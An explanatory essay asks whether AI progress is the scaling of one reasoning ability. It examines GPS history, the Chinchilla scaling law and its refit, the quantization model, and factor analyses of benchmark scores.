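# Is AI progress the scaling of a single faculty of reasoning?

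## What is claimed when AI progress is described as the scaling of reasoning?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Since about 2024, their developers have put much of their effort into reasoning, which here means working through a problem in steps before answering it. Some people describe AI progress as a whole as the growth of this one ability, which they expect to eventually amount to general intelligence, or competence across the range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Others hold that reasoning is one component among several. Still others think general capability is a single quantity but doubt that "reasoning" is the right name for it.

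The disagreement is easiest to see in mathematics. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026) recounts that three years ago OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said its models were good at grade-school mathematics. This year the company announced that they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. This is OpenAI's account of its own system, but even if it is heavily exaggerated, the change would be very large. Yet models of this kind retain nothing new between sessions, because the developer fixes their internal numbers when training ends and conversations do not alter them. Products that appear to remember a user do so by saving notes outside the model and pasting them into the next conversation.

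AI's progress from school arithmetic to research mathematics may show the growth of a single ability that will eventually improve its other work too, or it may show one component improving faster than the rest. The Korea Times leans towards the second reading because the fields that AI has changed (coding, mathematics and weather forecasting) all offer plentiful training data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Plenty of other work offers none of these.

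### How developers train and scale a language model

Training starts with pretraining. The developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token in a passage. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar and history, without anyone programming them in, to the extent that they help it predict text.

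A reasoning model has been trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Most of this training is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts when they succeed, usually on problems whose answers a program can check. As a result, the model can use more computation on a hard question by writing more.

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One common benchmark consists of problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Another, SimpleQA, consists of plain factual questions that models must answer without search tools. People dispute how good benchmark scores are as evidence of ability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), argues that AI does not "think" or "reason" as humans do and that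 researchers need better ways to measure machine cognition.

"Scaling" means increasing one of the inputs, and people who use the word often leave open which one. A developer can add parameters, add training data, or spend more compute (arithmetic operations) on training. A developer can also leave the model as it is and spend more compute on each answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, folds most of these together in *Three Observations* (2025), where he writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute (the compute spent on answers). In symbols, with I for intelligence, R for resources and a and b as constants:

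I ≈ a · log R + b

Each tenfold increase in R raises I by the same amount. Going from 1 unit of resources to 10 raises I as much as going from 10 to 100, so steady progress requires resources to grow exponentially.

That formula has no term for reasoning. Someone could accept all of it and still think that what grows is breadth of knowledge, skill at prediction, or a set of unrelated skills that all happen to improve with more spending.

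### Four claims that can come apart

The statement that AI progress is the scaling of reasoning combines four claims:

- The summary claim: one number per model predicts most of its benchmark scores.
- The cause claim: that number works because one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks.
- The identity claim: the underlying ability is reasoning.
- The sufficiency claim: enough growth in reasoning yields general intelligence without separate advances elsewhere.

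The summary claim can be true even if the cause claim is false. Suppose a developer runs separate teams for coding, image understanding and chemistry, and no team's work helps another's. If customers want all three, every release will improve on all three, and one number per model will predict its scores quite well even though no common ability underlies them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, calls this kind of world "contingent" in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at superficially unrelated tasks, and raising it improves performance on all of them. Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, so the scores alone cannot establish the cause claim.

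Psychologists faced this difficulty a century ago. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a commentator's essay, cites the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 explanation of the new intelligence tests, which defined intelligence as whatever the tests test. This definition let psychologists score people without having to know what the scores measured.

Even if the cause claim is true, the identity claim does not follow. In the early history of language models, according to Epoch AI, next-token prediction on relatively uncurated web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. This looks like a single underlying improvement with many effects, but what improved could be reasoning or the breadth of patterns the models had learned. A model that has learned more French, for example, will translate French better whether or not it draws inferences any better.

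If "reasoning" means whatever raises all the scores, the claim that AI progress is the scaling of reasoning is true by definition and uninformative. The claim is worth arguing about only if the word has a narrower sense. The software developer Walter van der Giessen (2026) offers a usable one in his blog post *Models Are Getting Dumber on Purpose*. He describes reasoning as a fairly small set of procedures applied repeatedly, such as breaking a problem into parts, tracking intermediate results, checking the work and backtracking when a step fails.

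A model can reason well in that sense and still be weak in other abilities. Van der Giessen's example is Qwen3.5 9B, a model small enough to run on a home computer. It scores roughly twice as high as the next best model of its size class on one composite index of intelligence. But on a knowledge benchmark from the same evaluator, its hallucination rate is around 80%, meaning that when it does not know a fact, it usually invents one. His figures come second-hand from leaderboards and show nothing about causes, so they do little more than illustrate the possibility.

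The identity claim can also hold without the sufficiency claim. Suppose that reasoning drives scores on every benchmark in use. A model could top all of them and prove a hard theorem, yet the next day retain neither the proof nor anything it learned from its failed attempts. Most benchmarks test each problem separately, so this lack would hardly lower its scores, but it would matter a great deal in a job where competence builds up over months.

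A strong enough reasoner could perhaps design the missing memory itself. As the sufficiency claim is worded, the memory would still be a separate advance, because somebody or something would have to build it, and more reasoning in the original model does not amount to having it.

The sufficiency claim also changes with the definition of "general intelligence". OpenAI's charter, quoted in Notes from the Circus, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, up to the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, according to remarks reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). A missing faculty matters under the charter's definition only where paid work needs it, while any missing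 faculty makes the claim false under Hassabis's.

### Who stands where

Hassabis clearly treats reasoning as one component. According to Kahn, he thinks that "one or two more breakthroughs" may be necessary, and he names learning from a few examples, continual learning and better long-term memory among the gaps. He also lists improved reasoning and planning, so he does not regard reasoning as finished. Rich Sutton treats reasoning as a component too, although his best-known essay, "The Bitter Lesson", favours general methods that exploit growing computation. On the page for *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

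| Position | Who | The view in one line |
|---|---|---|
| Capability is one scalable quantity | Sam Altman, in *Three Observations* | Intelligence rises with the logarithm of the resources spent |
| Reasoning is the driver | van der Giessen, in part | Labs are right to trade stored knowledge for reasoning skill |
| Reasoning is one component | Demis Hassabis, in Kahn; Rich Sutton, in Sequoia Capital | Other capacities, such as continual learning, are still missing |
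| General intelligence does not exist | Yann LeCun | Human intelligence is itself specialised |

Some of these views match the claims only loosely. Van der Giessen defends a design choice, which does not commit him to the sufficiency claim. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also has a separate objection. Kahn reports him saying at Davos that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence because they cannot predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. A person could believe that and still think general intelligence exists.

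Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the same meeting that models would reach "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields within two years. Such a short forecast does not place anyone in the table, because it is compatible both with one ability growing and with a well-funded developer improving many abilities at once. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is easier to place, alongside Altman. Notes from the Circus quotes his comparison of successive GPT models to a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a "smart high schooler", and objects that school grades measure distance only if development runs along a single line.

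### The General Problem Solver

The hope that general intelligence is mostly general reasoning is nearly as old as AI research. In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS). Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in propositional logic using only methods and knowledge specific to that task. With GPS, they wanted a few general methods that would work on many tasks (Laird and Rosenbloom, *In Pursuit of Mind*, 1992).

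The main method was means-ends analysis. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate it with a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The program compares the present state with the goal and finds the most important difference, a distance of more than 2,000 miles. It then picks the action that best reduces this difference, a commercial flight. The traveller has no ticket and is not at an airport, so cannot board yet. The program treats each obstacle as a new problem and applies the same procedure, which is not specific to travel, repeating this until it reaches an action the traveller can take at once.

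Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, shows how far he and his colleagues separated method from subject matter. The program's core dealt only with abstract objects, operators and differences. For each domain, a programmer had to write a separate "task environment" containing everything specific to it, including the routines that detected differences and the table that matched them to operators. This version had two finished environments, one for symbolic logic and one for the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. By Newell's rough count, the core took up 4,700 words of computer memory and the logic environment 2,100, so knowledge of one small, tidy domain took nearly half as much memory as the entire general reasoner.

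That division of labour was also the program's weakness. Much of the difficulty in a real problem lies in deciding which actions and features of the situation matter. The programmer made those decisions before GPS started, and Laird and Rosenbloom point out that GPS never addressed this difficulty directly.

The other problem was the size of the search. If each step offers B options and a solution takes D steps, there are B to the power D possible paths, so ten options over six steps make a million paths. In their later review of the field, Newell and Simon (1976) class means-ends analysis among the "weak methods", which limit this growth but don't prevent it. They contrast chess programs, some of which searched a million branches, with grandmasters, who seldom look at more than a hundred. Grandmasters recognise positions, which at their level may take something like 50,000 stored patterns.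 Newell and Simon conclude that a system would probably need very large stores of knowledge to match human experts in such tasks.

A rival school had reached a similar conclusion from work on DENDRAL, a narrow program that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical data. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1971), in *On Generality of Problem Solving*, drew from it the lesson that "knowledge is power". Newell and Simon counted DENDRAL among the few programs that worked at an expert level. Feigenbaum later argued that general methods alone will not constrain a system's search enough.

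GPS combined early versions of the identity and sufficiency claims, and the sufficiency claim failed because general reasoning did not give GPS general intelligence. This does not refute the modern version, because a language model takes problems in ordinary words, without a programmer to prepare them, and pretraining gives it far more knowledge than anyone could have written into a task environment by hand. A defender of the sufficiency claim can therefore say that the knowledge is already in place and only the reasoning still has to improve. That is true only if the stored knowledge remains adequate as the reasoning improves, and it does not appear to in small models like the one van der Giessen describes.

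## What do scaling laws show about general capability?

The General Problem Solver got its knowledge from programmers, but a language model acquires its knowledge in pretraining. Pretraining improves with scale so regularly that researchers can describe the improvement with a formula. People who think of capability as one quantity rely heavily on this regularity, although part of their case is older than language models.

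### The case for a single quantity

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI methods that can use more computation eventually overtake those that depend on what researchers already know, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. His evidence comes from several fields over 70 years of AI research. Chess researchers built their understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

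The essayist Gwern Branwen made a similar case for language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of its predecessor. Given a few examples in its prompt, it could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and answer analogy questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, though nobody had trained it specifically for any of these tasks. Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data.

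Branwen explains why predicting text would require sophistication by following a model's errors, measured in bits per character, as they shrink. A model that guesses blindly needs 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. Associations between words take it below 3, and at around 2 the sentences start to make sense. People manage roughly 0.7. Near that level, a model has already learned the easy regularities, and its remaining errors are things like predicting that ice cream in a freezer will "melt". To remove those errors, it has to learn something about causes, logic and what other people are doing.

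This is a good argument because it explains why a single training objective would improve arithmetic and translation together. GPT-3 had just done both. Branwen admits that the reasoning alone had never convinced him, since a model might keep learning surface facts forever without reaching the harder skills. He changed his mind because training did produce those skills.

But both writers are defending a general *method*, which does not imply a general *ability*. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to build only the methods that can capture this complexity. One learning procedure might give a network a master skill that serves every task, as the cause claim requires, or a million unrelated skills.

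### The Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and recorded each one's loss. For a single token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows as the model gives the right token less probability. The loss of a model is the average over a large body of text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it with this formula:

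L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure which name follows "My sister is called".
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

The exponents α and β determine how quickly the size and data terms shrink. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Putting in the figures for two models of the time, Gopher and Chinchilla, which took about the same amount of compute to train, gives:

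| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size term (A/N^α) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Data term (B/D^β) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, which raises its predicted loss a little, but its extra data lowers the loss by about three times as much. Its predicted loss of 1.94 is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 14% every time. Gopher's 1.99 corresponds to slightly under 14%, so the predicted difference is tiny.

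Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to check their prediction, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. They had chosen the split between parameters and data purely to reduce the loss, and scores rose on nearly everything. This is about the best evidence from pretraining for the view that capability is a single quantity.

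The law is now of historical interest, and its published constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt from Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered about 240 of the original data points from a figure by reading off the position and colour of each dot. Fitting the same formula again gave them E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponents too coarsely, and its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of the team's lead authors later confirmed. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needs about 70 training tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

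In the worked example, it also cuts Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher by about half, from 0.057 to 0.026. Chinchilla's distance from the floor, the most loss that more parameters and data could ever remove, falls from about 0.25 to 0.16. The law keeps the same form, but the amount of improvement it predicts is still possible depends on the details of a curve fit.

The floor also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) puts it at about 1.87 for C4, a large collection of web pages. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the law describes Hoffmann's own runs well, but its predictions get worse the more a new run's compute exceeds that of the runs used to fit it.

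Even the ratio of 20 is now less of a target for developers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run train a small one on far more text than that ratio implies.

### Loss is an average over many predictions

The curve is just as smooth after these corrections, and that smoothness suggests a single growing ability. However, each point averages millions of predictions that require very different things, such as closing a bracket, recalling a capital city or finishing a sum.

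A model can gain or lose an entire skill without visibly changing that average. Branwen compares a model that picks "he" or "she" at random with one that always matches the pronoun to the name. Any reader would notice the difference at once, but it changes the average by less than 0.02 bits per character.

A model with lower loss on average can still have higher loss on some kinds of text. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, an older model with more than twice as many parameters, on separate portions of a text collection called The Pile. Chinchilla did better on almost all of them, often by a wide margin, but Jurassic-1 had lower loss on mathematics problems (1.037 bits per byte against 1.111) and on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system.

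### How many separate skills can produce one smooth law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a smooth scaling law can arise without any general ability. They suppose that predicting text depends on many separate facts and skills, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and the model learns the most useful ones first.

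They then assume that usefulness falls off as a power law, so that the quantum in position k on the list helps with a share of predictions proportional to

1/k^(1+s)

where s is a positive constant. If s were 1, the tenth quantum would come up a hundredth as often as the first.

Now take a model that has learned the first n quanta. It has a low loss on predictions that rely on those and a high loss on predictions that rely on the rest. Its avoidable loss is therefore proportional to how often the unlearned quanta come up. Adding up all the shares beyond position n gives a total that is approximately proportional to

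1/n^s

This is a power law. With s = 0.4, doubling the number of quanta cuts the avoidable loss by about 24%, whether the model goes from 100 quanta to 200 or from a million to two million. The model learns each skill abruptly, but there are so many skills, each reducing the loss so little, that the total loss falls smoothly.

The last step relates n to model size and training data, the quantities developers scale. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the avoidable loss falls as 1/N^s. If a model needs to see a quantum a fixed number of times before learning it, rarer quanta require more text, and the avoidable loss falls as 1/D^(s/(1+s)). These two power laws have the same form as the size and data terms in the Chinchilla law.

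Michaud and colleagues tried this first on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks. In each, a small network receives a string of 100 bits and must output whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. The input also identifies the subtask, but the network has to learn from examples which three bits matter, and finding them for one subtask does not reveal them for any other. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following the power law above. The network's performance on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then improved suddenly, but the average loss over all 500 fell along a smooth power law, much like the curves people cite as evidence of one growing ability.

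Real language models fit the account less neatly. The same researchers examined Pythia, a family of openly available models, one token at a time. On some tokens the loss drops abruptly at a certain model size, as it would if a single quantum were responsible. On most tokens it improves at several sizes, which they attribute to several quanta contributing to the same prediction. They also tried to find the quanta directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters the smallest model seemed to use in predicting them. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but not a strong test of it. They say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and that a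 smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

The quantization model also underestimates the data exponent in the Epoch AI refit. Given the refit's size exponent of 0.348, the model implies a data exponent of about 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes a similar, more general pattern in which the model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

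Later work keeps parts of the idea. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses a model of the data to derive the power-law distribution of subtasks that Michaud and colleagues had to assume, but suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study models trained repeatedly on a limited set of text, which may become common as compute outgrows the supply of new text. The Chinchilla law adds its size and data terms separately, so it implies that a shortage of text raises every model's loss by the same amount. In their experiments, the shortage raised loss more for larger models. A formula based on the skill-learning view, in which size and data jointly limit learning, fitted the results better than either the Chinchilla law or the original quantization model. I count this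 as mild support for that view, since the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

Other explanations involve neither discrete skills nor a general ability. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of the loss to interference between features, which arises because a language model represents many more features than its internal representation has dimensions. A wider model has less interference, and this part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width. Because several mechanisms could produce a power law, a power law alone does not show which of them is at work. As long as the quantization model is possible, even if it is false, a smooth curve does not imply a single ability.

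### Separate laws for separate skills

If one ability drove every score, the best split of a training budget between parameters and data should be about the same for every task. Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested this by fitting separate laws to separate skills. The best split had more parameters for questions about factual knowledge and more data for writing code. The difference remained after they corrected for how much of each kind of text the models had trained on. They also found that changing the text used to measure the loss could shift the calculated best model size by nearly 50%.

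Hoffmann and colleagues had found a much smaller difference. They repeated part of their analysis on web text alone and on code alone, and the best model size grew with compute at almost the same rate (exponents of 0.50 and 0.53). But the best size for two skills can grow at the same rate even if the skills need different amounts of data at every compute budget. They also trained separate models on each kind of text, so the skills never had to share one network's capacity.

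A defender of the cause claim can accept the result of Roberts and colleagues. They could reasonably reply that knowledge and code may draw on one common ability, and that each also needs something extra, such as storage for facts. But they would then have to give up the simplest version of the claim, that a model's position on a single scale determines how well it does at everything.

### From loss to test scores, and the dispute over sudden abilities

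Customers care about what a model can do, but its loss is a poor direct measure of that. After extrapolating GPT-3's loss curve, Branwen said he did not know what abilities the next reduction in loss would bring.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, collected the benchmark scores of about 100 public models rather than training new ones. They assumed that a few underlying dimensions of capability account for the scores, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. Under these assumptions, each task's score follows an S-shaped curve, staying near the bottom while capability is low, then climbing and levelling off near the top. With this method they could predict larger models' performance on difficult tasks from smaller models' results, and GPT-4's performance as an agent (a model that takes actions in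 several steps) from simpler benchmarks.

This supports something close to the summary claim, except that it takes a few numbers to describe each model instead of one. It doesn't establish the cause claim, because the researchers only observed finished models. Those models' scores would look much the same in the "contingent" world, where developers improve unrelated abilities side by side.

The S-shaped curve also bears on a dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues recount that two groups had documented tasks on which larger models do qualitatively better than smaller ones, and that Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps are an artefact of the scoring rule. It is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right, and suppose for simplicity that the model's chance of getting each token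 right is independent of the others:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. If the scoring rule gave partial credit, the score would rise gradually.

Some jumps may still reflect sudden changes inside the model. Michaud and colleagues cite work on induction heads, components found in many language models that form in a discrete transition during training. The strict scoring rule may also be the one that matters for a sum or a computer program, since an answer with one wrong digit is useless. In that case, a sudden rise in the score means the model has suddenly become more useful, even if nothing sudden happened inside it.

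Settling this dispute would not settle the cause claim. If there are many separate quanta, scores can rise suddenly on a task that depends on just one of them, and gradually on a task that depends on many spread along the list. A single ability can also produce either kind of rise, depending on how the test converts ability into a score.

### What pretraining laws establish

Scaling laws offer real but limited support for the summary claim. Among models built to the same recipe, more compute reliably lowers loss, and lower loss usually means better scores on most tasks. Compute alone is a poor predictor of scores across different recipes. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same training compute but differed by 7.6 points on MMLU. Loss is a better predictor, but it has exceptions. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects and four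 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. Four of those eight were college mathematics, formal logic, mathematical induction and logical arguments.

This comparison covers only one pair of models, and small differences on individual tests can be noise. Still, it counts against reading falling loss as growing reasoning. Chinchilla was better at predicting every kind of text tested and did much better on tests of knowledge, but it failed to improve on some of the tests that most obviously call for reasoning.

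A larger pretraining run cannot show whether scores rose because one underlying ability improved, since extra parameters and text affect every skill at once. Testing this requires improving one ability on its own and checking whether the others improve too.

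## Do benchmark scores reduce to one general factor?

Scaling laws also don't show how closely a model's skills go together. Researchers can measure this by comparing many finished models on many benchmarks. If models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the others, one number per model will carry most of the information in the table of scores, as the summary claim requires.

Psychologists have compared people in this way since Charles Spearman's work in 1904. They start from the correlation between two tests, which is 1 if the scores rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. People with better verbal skills tend to have better spatial skills, better memories and quicker processing. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, the positive manifold. *Evidence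 of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, by Ilić and Gignac, puts the average correlation among people's scores at about 0.45 to 0.50. A single statistical dimension, the general factor, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

Language models' scores correlate more strongly than that. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median correlation of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One passage of its write-up swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.) Some pairs had as few as five models in common. Mixing old and new models raises the correlations, because newer models do better on nearly everything.

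### Extracting a general factor

Suppose a table lists each model's scores on twelve benchmarks, six in mathematics and six in coding. Suppose also that the correlations between benchmarks match Epoch AI's medians of 0.79 within a group and 0.68 between groups.

The researcher first rescales each benchmark so that its scores have a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely scores spread). The twelve benchmarks then have a total variance of 12. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across the models, keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are twelve.

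In symbols, each component satisfies

R w = λ w

where R is the 12-by-12 table of correlations, w is the list of weights and λ is the eigenvalue. Multiplying the weights by the table gives the same weights again, scaled by λ.

This example is regular enough to solve by hand. If all the weights are equal, λ is the sum of any row of R:

1 + 5 × 0.79 + 6 × 0.68 = 9.03

If the weights are positive for mathematics and negative for coding, the correlations between the groups count against the sum:

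1 + 5 × 0.79 − 6 × 0.68 = 0.87

The other ten components compare benchmarks within the same group, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.79 = 0.21.

| Component | What it measures | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Average over all twelve benchmarks | 9.03 | 75% |
| Second | Mathematics minus coding | 0.87 | 7% |
| Remaining ten | Differences within a group | 0.21 each | 18% together |

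A common rule keeps only components with eigenvalues above 1, because anything smaller accounts for less variance than a single benchmark does. Here the rule gives one factor, although the example was built with two groups. A more careful method, parallel analysis, compares the eigenvalues with those from random numbers. It also gives one factor here, because the second eigenvalue of a random table this size is usually a little above 1.

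If the researcher adds two more benchmarks to each group, making eight of each kind, and the correlations stay the same, the second eigenvalue rises to 1.09 and the rule now gives two factors. The number of factors therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks the researcher includes.

### What factor analysis adds

Principal components summarise all the variation in the scores, including the quirks and noise of individual benchmarks. Factor analysis tries to explain only what the benchmarks share. Its simplest version assumes that, for each model and benchmark,

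score = loading × general factor + a part unique to the benchmark

A benchmark's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on the general factor. If the parts of the scores unique to each benchmark are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two benchmarks must equal the product of their loadings. Researchers can therefore test a one-factor model by comparing these products with the observed correlations.

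In the worked example, the best single factor has a loading of about 0.85 on every benchmark, which implies a correlation of 0.73 for every pair. The real correlation is 0.79 for one kind of pair and 0.68 for the other, so the single-factor estimate is slightly too low for the first kind and slightly too high for the second.

Adding a smaller factor for each group removes these errors completely. In this bifactor model, the general factor accounts for 68% of the variance and the group factors for 11%, while the remaining 21% is unique to individual benchmarks. But a model with no general factor, only one factor for mathematics and one for coding, also fits the table exactly if the two factors correlate at 0.86. The scores therefore can't be used to choose between the two models, and two studies of the same data can report different results, one a general factor and the other several correlated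 abilities.

### Results from real models

Researchers have run this kind of analysis on several collections of scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used a public test suite from the GPT-3 era. Ilić and Gignac took scores from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and removed near-copies of models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) ran its own tests on a broad mix of tasks, including summarisation, dialogue and legal questions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed widely used benchmarks, and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used models' answers to individual questions.

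| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | How they chose the structure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity | Three correlated factors, 82% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then comparison of fit | General factor (66%) plus a knowledge and reading factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1 and 85% of variance | Eight factors |
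| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor, 75% of variance |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Comparison of six possible structures | General factor plus one factor per benchmark |

Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor that accounts for the same share of variance as the first component in the worked example, which had two groups. Their result shows that the benchmarks overlap heavily, but it doesn't rule out smaller groups of abilities underneath.

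Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests had a mean correlation of 0.73, and parallel analysis indicated one factor. But a one-factor model reproduced the correlations poorly, scoring 0.81 on a fit index for which they required at least 0.95. Based on research on people, they had expected four abilities (fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge) beneath a general factor. That model also failed, giving negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a bifactor model, but still had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the model's factors explained.

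Their table of correlations shows that the human categories fitted badly because a benchmark's label is a poor guide to which other benchmarks it resembles. They had classed HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene most plausibly continues, as a test of fluid reasoning. It correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they had classed as reading, but at only 0.45 with a set of elementary mathematics questions also classed as fluid reasoning.

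Hardy and colleagues tested the single factor more severely by using it to predict answers they had held back. When they compared a correct answer with a wrong one, the single-factor model had given the correct answer a higher probability of being right 90% of the time. The bifactor model did so 95% of the time. A model with six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark, also reached 95%, but it cannot explain why scores on different benchmarks correlate. The researchers prefer the bifactor model and call a purely one-factor structure untenable. Even so, the single factor accounted for most of the predictive accuracy, and none of the six structures they tested fully explained the links between individual questions.

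### Why the studies count different numbers of factors

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. A component with an eigenvalue of 1 accounts for 10% of the variance in a set of ten benchmarks, but only 2.3% in the set of 44 that Maimon and colleagues used, so much smaller factors can meet the same threshold. They also required the factors together to explain 85% of the variance, which tends to give a higher count than a method that stops at the dominant factor.

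Maimon and colleagues also chose to treat their factors as uncorrelated. They point out that the correlations between tasks don't determine a unique set of factors, because a rotated set fits equally well. A rotation that gives each factor its own cluster of tasks will spread a general factor across all the clusters. They don't claim that eight is the correct number of factors. Language models produced the factor names, such as "graduate-level reasoning", from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings.

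The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Burnell and colleagues used a suite with several direct measures of next-token prediction, and these formed a separate factor. It correlated with the reasoning factor at only 0.22, and with so few models the true value could be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.53. This factor could not have appeared in the later studies, because their benchmarks measure whether models can complete tasks, not prediction loss. The evidence for a separate factor is weak, since the three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, although a second statistical method produced broadly the same three groups. But it agrees with Chinchilla's results, where lower loss did not improve scores on every reasoning test.

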